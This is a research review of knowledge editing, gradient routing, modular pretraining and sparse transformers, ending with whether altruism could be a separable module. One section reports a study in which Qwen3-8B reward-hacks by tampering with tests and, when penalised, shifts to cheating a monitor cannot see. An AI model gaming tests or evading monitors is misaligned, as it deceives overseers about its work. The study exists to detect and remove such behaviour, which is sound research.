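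The advantage of editing the lookup layers appeared when Guo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead. The models edited there gave the new sport more often than the other edited models, by a margin of more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models edited at the layers identified by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers.

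These results are compatible with the finding of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether the new answer appeared at all. Editing almost any layer can achieve that, but editing the lookup layers replaces more of what the model stored. The advantage of editing the lookup layers was less consistent in other tests. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in a given sport, such as basketball, most choices of where to edit worked about equally well.

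Later work suggests that a developer need not locate each fact separately. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared editing every fact at one fixed layer with editing each at its own best layer. For Llama-2-7B on CounterFact, accuracy was 99.95% with the fixed layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The largest differences were on a set of biographies, where GPT-2 XL scored 82.6% and 89.0% respectively. The best fixed layer differed between models. Choosing it by causal tracing worked better than choosing at random, so tracing has some value for selecting a layer for a whole model, even if it is uninformative about a single fact. A quicker method, which compares the training signals for the old and new answers, usually did slightly better than tracing.

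This pattern has limits. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) edited facts in English and estimated how well each edit would carry over to Hindi. The best layer to edit ranged from 4 to 24, and no layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried every block of four layers on 500 facts because the usual settings did not transfer reliably between models. By contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that process speech, editing places with larger tracing effects did work better.

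### Consequences that do not follow

An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also stop the model from naming it as a Paris landmark. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and found that the leading editing methods often failed to produce them.

The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* reports that the edited model placed the tower in Rome as long as the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower", but talked about the Colosseum when the question started from Rome. It also reports that after an edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the model still answered "French" if the prompt identified her by one of her films. This follows from the formula, since the edit acts strongly only on keys similar to the one for her name.

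An edit can also affect facts it was not meant to change. The same author edited GPT-2 to replace "milk" with "cow's dung" as the source of cheese. This lowered the probability of "milk" for every other cheese the author measured. A separate edit to cheddar lowered the probability of "milk" more for "cheese" than for "cheddar". But in another test, editing "cheese" had no effect on the French word "fromage". Edits spread to words with similar keys, and that similarity only partly matches what a person would mean by the concept of cheese.

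Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that the edits mostly link a name to a word. They tested nine methods on four data sets. After an edit to make Darrieux's mother tongue English, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". That result alone could be misleading, because an unedited model that knows she spoke French might correctly give the same answer. More convincingly, when Liu and colleagues edited in the statement that her language is *not* English, the models said that it is. All nine methods also did much worse when the models were asked whether the new fact was true or false.

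### Success under realistic conditions

The usual tests make editing look more reliable than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models to correct their wrong answers, one at a time, and then let them answer freely. Earlier tests mostly used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first name wrong, it still receives "Horacio" and can score on "Coppola". The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any mistakes that follow.

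The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Method | How it stores the new fact | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tuning | 100% | 61.1% |
| ROME | Rank-one edit to one layer | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | Edit spread over several layers | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | Weight changes predicted by a second network | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | Added memory | 99.8% | 21.6% |
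| GRACE | Added memory | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average fell to 38.5%. GRACE and WISE did worst, mainly because the models gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. The simpler methods did better but still failed on about four questions in ten.

### From one edit to thousands

A single edit can occasionally ruin a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found ROME edits that pushed perplexity above 1,000 in each of three models. The subjects of these edits were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt. Part of the problem seems to have been that ROME's code used an averaged key in some parts of its formula and an unaveraged one in others, so the denominator could come close to zero and make the update enormous. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of the code.

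A more general problem is that repeated editing damages the model. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, ROME could handle only about ten successive edits before the model got worse. MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once, but in practice corrections arrive over time, and each new edit disturbs the earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues tested editing under realistic conditions, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

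A natural remedy is to forbid changes that would affect other knowledge. *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts edits to the null space of the keys it protects, meaning that the change ΔW must satisfy:

ΔW k = 0 for every protected key k

Suppose the Eiffel Tower's key is (0.6, 0.8) and a protected key is (1, 0). The ordinary edit, without C, changes the output for the protected key by 60% as much as the output for the Eiffel Tower's key. The restricted edit responds only to a key's second number, so it leaves the output for the protected key unchanged. But it has to be 25% larger, because it can use only part of the Eiffel Tower's key. With enough independent keys to protect, no exact solution would exist. The protection also covers only the keys in the sample, and it doesn't update other facts that follow from the new one.

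Making successive edits remains an open problem. The method in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) beat AlphaEdit and two methods designed for long sequences of edits over the first 20 edits to Llama-3.1-8B, but its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. In November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still described forgetting earlier edits and losing general ability as key challenges, and investigated why editing facts one after another works less well than editing them all together.

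### Keeping new facts outside the network

Another solution is to leave the weights unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) stores the edits separately and retrieves the relevant ones for each question. Kim (2026), in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, adds an external layer of records to a small language model. Each record holds the subject's name, the model's activations where the answer should begin, and the answer itself. A record activates only if the name appears word for word in the last 64 tokens and the current activations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 to the stored ones. The layer then raises the score of each answer token above all others until the answer is complete.

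After 10,000 successive edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases. Its answers to 98.2% of unrelated questions stayed the same, and its perplexity changed by 0.003%. When fine-tuned instead, the same model recalled at most 36.3% of the facts, and its perplexity rose above 1,000.

This is the most predictable intervention on facts so far. A developer can read or delete any record and predict roughly when it will take effect. But the high score is partly due to the design, because the layer sets the answer directly instead of changing what the model uses to reason. A question about "the famous iron tower by Gustave Eiffel" would not activate a record for "Eiffel Tower", so the edit still would not carry over to answers that depend on the new fact.

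### Why a trait is harder to rewrite

ROME needs a subject to look up and a new answer to insert, and generosity has neither. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied fact editors to moral judgements, using the last token of the phrase for an action as the key. Even a perfect edit of this kind changes the verdict on only one action, whereas a moral disposition covers countless actions that nobody has listed. Kim's records have the same limitation, because no name in a prompt reliably signals that generosity is called for.

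Mazzawi and Wunder (2025) offer a possible way around this in *Transmuting prompts into weights*. They derive a method for condensing the effect of any piece of a prompt into a reusable change to the weights, so an edit could start from a description of a trait instead of a single fact. But such an edit would have to act on nearly every input, so it would lose the narrow trigger that limits the side effects of a fact edit.

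The experiment on truthfulness closest to that of Hase and colleagues gave a similar result. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from an earlier finding that steering 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads made its answers more truthful. The earlier researchers had used probes to choose the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Steering these heads with the usual difference-of-averages vectors did work much better than steering random ones.

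Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The chosen heads now did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but 16 random heads were often just as good. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were as effective, although none had stood out in the probing. The original advantage had come from how the researchers built the vectors, not from truthfulness being stored in those heads.

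This may encourage a developer who only wants a higher truthfulness score, since edits in many parts of the network can raise it. But if an edit can succeed at a head that has no special connection with truthfulness, the developer can infer little from its success about what else that head does or which other behaviours the edit will change.

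## Building separable modules in during training

In ordinary training, a network can store a skill wherever that reduces its errors, so researchers have to search for it afterwards and often disturb something else when they change it. Researchers can instead choose the location first and train the network to store the skill there.

### What counts as a module

Researchers use the word "module" both for a separable part that does one job and for a general-purpose part that a network repeats many times, as *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) points out. A block of layers that runs twice is a module only in the second sense.

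The most direct way to measure modularity is to remove part of the network, then compare the damage to the task it handles with the damage to everything else. Ordinary language models already show some modularity by this measure, because removing the neurons behind one kind of task did much less damage to other kinds. Researchers can also record which parts are active on which inputs, but a part may be active without being needed. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure, and *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) uses three separate tests to decide whether a network has formed distinct pathways.

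Mixture-of-experts models look modular because a router sends each token through only a few of their alternative MLPs, called experts. But developers usually train the router to reduce prediction errors and spread the work evenly, which doesn't require each expert to cover a subject that a person would recognise. One expert might handle common words and another a part of speech. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) argues that using experts evenly does not make them specialised. Its method groups examples that would change the weights in similar ways. This improved accuracy at classifying English text, but the groups need not match human categories either.

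Some experts are linked to a behaviour. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) compared how often each expert was active on pairs of inputs showing opposite behaviours, such as safe and unsafe answers. They switched the relevant experts on or off to control the model. This is closer to steering than to modular design, because they had to find the experts after training.

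### Gradient routing

For each training example, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With g for the gradient and η for the step size, the update is:

W ← W − ηg

Gradient routing multiplies each entry of the gradient by a number m that depends on the example's label:

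W ← W − η(m × g)

Suppose that a network has one ordinary weight, 0.50, and one weight reserved for biology, 0.20. A biology text produces the gradient (0.3, 0.4), and the step size is 0.1:

ordinary training: (0.50, 0.20) → (0.47, 0.16)

gradient routing with m = (0, 1): (0.50, 0.20) → (0.50, 0.16)

The network still uses both weights to process the text, but training on that text updates only the reserved one. After training, the developer can set the reserved weight to zero.

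Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Their version blocks the gradient at chosen activations rather than at the weights, which also changes what earlier layers learn. In one experiment, they trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with digits 0 to 4 routed to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the last 16. A second network, given only the last 16 numbers, could redraw digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

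Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed the learning for one token, "California", to a single number in the residual stream. Adding to that number later made the model write about California. This is ordinary steering, except that they chose the direction before training. The same number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though they hadn't routed those words. They call this absorption, meaning that once part of the network has begun to specialise, it tends to pick up related material without labels.

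To remove an ability, the researchers added extra neurons to some layers, trained the model from scratch while directing the labelled text to those neurons, and then deleted them. Brief further training repaired the damage from the deletion. In a small model trained on children's stories, this removed what the model had learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When only some of those stories were labelled, the method worked better than leaving the labelled ones out of training. Absorption would explain this, because the deleted neurons had also learned from unlabelled stories.

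### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and called the result selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to confine its knowledge of biology to one attention head out of 32 and 64 MLP neurons out of 4,096 in each layer. The program treated three kinds of text differently:

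| Text | Change to training | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Blocks updates outside the biology part | Biology part only |
| Labelled as something else | Sets the biology part to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | None | All |

The second row trains the rest of the network to work without the biology part, so deleting that part later does less harm. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Of the remaining articles, the researchers treated 10% as labelled and 90% as unlabelled.

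The researchers compared the finished model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the model trained with selective gradient masking was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. Its final performance on the neighbouring sciences was between that of the two filtered models, so it had kept some knowledge of chemistry and medicine while learning less biology from articles on those subjects.

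The method slightly weakened the model's other knowledge. Its loss on general topics matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. Filtering avoided this drawback because the computation it saved went to training on other subjects.

Shilov and colleagues measured tolerance of wrong labels in a smaller model, with 64 million weights, which learned from English and Spanish stories. They wanted to remove Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens:

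965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

By the same measure, a filter that misses this text lets through 100% of it. The leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest model is tiny.

A removal is not worth much if brief training can undo it. The table gives the amount of biology text it took to bring the Wikipedia model back to the level of one that had never lost its biology:

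| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on the unwanted subject. The difference suggests that RMU mostly hides knowledge that the other three methods keep out of the remaining weights. Some of masking's resistance to relearning may come from the model being slightly worse in general, since its relearning eventually followed the same course as an equally weak model trained on filtered data.

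All these results measure how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, and the researchers expect that someone could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

### Filtering and modules at larger scale

The obvious alternative is to filter the unwanted subject out of the training data, which can be very effective. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents left a model with 1.8 billion weights as weak on the unwanted subject as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less computation. But Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument, since it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. If virology had been filtered out, a hospital that needed it would require a separately trained model.

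Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, address this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They add several small MLPs beside the main one in each layer, and the developer turns each on or off with a switch s that is 1 or 0:

output = core(h) + s₁ × virology(h) + s₂ × cybersecurity(h) + …

Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router. During training, the label on the text determines which module is active.

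Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separately filtered models on children's stories. Each model's score was the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. Both methods scored 0.99 on a topic such as alien encounters when the module for that topic was switched on. GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines when the module for them was switched off, and a model trained without them scored 0.65. On all the other stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering scored 0.96.

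Deleting a module removes only what the model didn't learn from the rest of the training text. The score of 0.65 shows this limit, which no training method of this kind can avoid. For example, a model that has never read a story about a deadline can still write a passable one, because it has read about time, worry and work.

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM matched filtering at both keeping and removing these subjects, and resisted retraining about as well. Turning on several modules together did no harm, so one training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In larger models, removal weakened the targeted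 abilities more, while the harm to other abilities stayed small.

Even this isolation is partial by design. In the 800-million-weight model, text on the four subjects also updated the shared weights half the time, which made the model better at those subjects but less modular. The retraining test assumed an attacker with only about half a million tokens per subject. A LessWrong forum discussion, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the longer-term worry that a capable enough model could work out the missing knowledge for itself.

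### Putting a bad habit in a module

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for traits, because it targets a way of behaving rather than a subject such as virology. The behavior is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. The method adds two sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor spots cheating, only the set to be deleted learns from that attempt.

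Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles that it could pass by tampering with the test, using a monitor that could detect only one kind of tampering. When they penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped that kind but cheated in another way on about 26% of its attempts. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had a similar result. With gradient routing, the full model still cheated, but deleting the second set of neurons reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. After the deletion, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

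When Ward and colleagues trained and deleted the same extra neurons without routing, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts. Preventative steering, which persona-vector researchers use to keep a model from acquiring a trait during fine-tuning, reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In a related experiment, Qwen3-32B learned programming from another model's work, some of which contained cheating, and never cheated after the deletion, even when prompts encouraged it.

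This is promising for controlling character, because the habit of cheating and the skill of solving puzzles developed in the same training and could still be separated. But the model could solve the puzzles without cheating, and a monitor could correctly label at least some of the cheating. It is less obvious how anyone would label each act of generosity.

### Four experts modelled on the brain

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, tried to build separate modules for broad kinds of thinking. They took five small models, with up to 3 billion weights, and made four copies of every layer as experts in language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. These categories come from human brain networks that neuroscientists have identified by measuring activity during different tasks.

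Training had three stages. First, GPT-4o labelled each sentence in 3,055 worked answers with one of the four categories, and each expert trained on the sentences in its category. Next, the router learned to choose the right expert for each token. Finally, the whole model trained on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. The experts remained specialised after this stage, although nothing enforced it.

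Removing an expert had roughly the expected effect, with some exceptions:

| Expert removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Language | Large losses on nearly all tests |
| Logic | Large losses on both maths tests |
| Social | Slight gains on maths |
| World knowledge | Losses on some groups of exam subjects, often shared with other experts |

A developer could not safely remove the language expert, since nearly every input passes through it in the early layers. The gains from removing the social expert suggest that the router sometimes sent maths to the wrong expert.

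AlKhamissi and colleagues say the design matches or beats comparable models, but whether it does depends on the comparison. The table shows accuracy for three versions of each Llama model after training on the same amount of data. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model and design | School maths | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary | 36.8% | 29.7% | 30.4% |
| 1B, experts without assigned roles | 30.5% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
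| 1B, four brain-like experts | 34.7% | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| 3B, ordinary | 58.0% | 48.6% | 44.1% |
| 3B, experts without assigned roles | 51.6% | 45.2% | 42.2% |
| 3B, four brain-like experts | 57.2% | 45.4% | 42.0% |

Splitting the model into experts lowered its scores, and assigning roles to the experts partly reversed the drop. The larger model still scored about three points lower on MMLU than the ordinary design, and it has to store four copies of each layer.

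The specialisation also depended on whether the experts had separate attention mechanisms. When they shared one, as in most mixture-of-experts models, the 1-billion-weight Llama specialised as intended but the 3-billion-weight one did not. Nobody has yet shown that the version with separate attention works above 3 billion weights.

In the examples that AlKhamissi and colleagues print, routing everything through the language and social experts made replies more sympathetic, while replies without the social expert were coherent but colder. They report no ratings or counts for this, so it is unclear how often it works. It is also unclear what the social expert learned. Its training examples covered irony, deception, indirect speech, other people's beliefs and the causes of emotions. These are skills of social understanding, which people need for deceiving others as much as for helping them.

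### Networks with most of their weights missing

Gradient routing requires a label for each ability. OpenAI researchers tried a more general way to separate a network's computations in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many computations.

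They trained these models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, which has nine connections, closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early MLP produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

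Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, then compares the average with a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 0.15:

nested list, 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens: 2/10 = 0.20, so two closing brackets

nested list, 2 opening brackets in 40 tokens: 2/40 = 0.05, so one closing bracket

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would get long nested lists wrong, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also got them wrong. Few of the other methods have produced such a specific prediction from a model's internals alone.

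However, a circuit can be readable without being a separable module. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network and use only nine of them to close quotations. Deleting those components stops the model from closing quotations, but might also affect other behaviour.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the best models. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability, but only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this limit as a challenge in November 2026.

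Other work from 2026 has extended the approach without removing that limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights each have a meaning that can be stated, far more than in ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models trained to suggest steps in mathematical proofs. These models have about 416 million weights, of which 90% are set to zero, leaving about 42 million.

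Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest doing the same for an important behaviour such as deception, so that only a narrow part of a large model would need a readable counterpart.

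### Could altruism be a module?

Several research groups have tried to design empathy into artificial agents. They often start from psychology's distinction between sharing someone's feelings (affective empathy) and understanding them (cognitive empathy). *Toward Artificial Empathy for Human-Centered Design* (2023) reviews this distinction. Some of the designs it covers add a separate part that adjusts the agent's emotional response according to its mood, personality and relationship with the other person.

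Most of this work uses small simulations. Feng, Zeng and Lu built a brain-inspired model of affective empathy in 2022 and applied it to a task in which one agent can rescue another. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adds a model of other agents' minds. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) builds empathy into agents that act on predictions about their surroundings, but only in simulation.

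A much simpler agent shows why altruism can be separable in such a world. Let the agent choose actions by:

value = own gain + w × other agent's gain

If a rescue leaves the agent 3 points worse off and the other agent 10 points better off, its value is −3 + 10w, where w is the weight the agent gives to the other's welfare. The agent therefore attempts the rescue whenever w is above 0.3. Altruism here is a single number, w, which a designer can change without affecting what the agent knows.

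The formula works because the simulation supplies both gains, whereas a language model has to work out who is affected, what they want and whether an action would help, using the same knowledge and reasoning it uses for everything else. In Llama, most of the effect on giving came from features that were also active on questions about maths, logic or film reviews. A module that contained all of altruism would therefore contain much of the model. At most, one could hope to separate something like w, the weight the model gives to other people's interests once it has worked out what they are.

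Evidence from the human brain gives some support for that narrower aim. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents* cites a 2009 study of patients with brain damage, which found that emotional and cognitive empathy could each be impaired without the other. But neither kind of empathy is the same as altruism, and *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) lists several brain areas that seem to be involved in empathy.

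Ward and colleagues' result is better evidence because they separated a tendency from a skill in a language model. Generosity would be harder to separate because it appears throughout the training text, in novels, news and advice columns. If a developer routed some of this text to a module and then deleted the module, the model would probably still be fairly generous, just as a model trained without stories about deadlines can still write a story about one. Through absorption, the module might also learn from unlabelled examples of generosity, but it might learn politeness, sympathy and the habit of dividing things equally as well.

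A researcher could use current methods to test this directly by fine-tuning a model on choices that differ only in how much they benefit someone else, and routing the generous ones to a set of new neurons. The researcher would then vary the output of those neurons from zero to full strength. If the neurons isolate generosity, giving in the Dictator Game should change smoothly, including in versions where an equal split isn't the generous answer, while maths scores and the model's predictions about other people's feelings should stay the same. No gradient-routing experiment has tried this with generosity.
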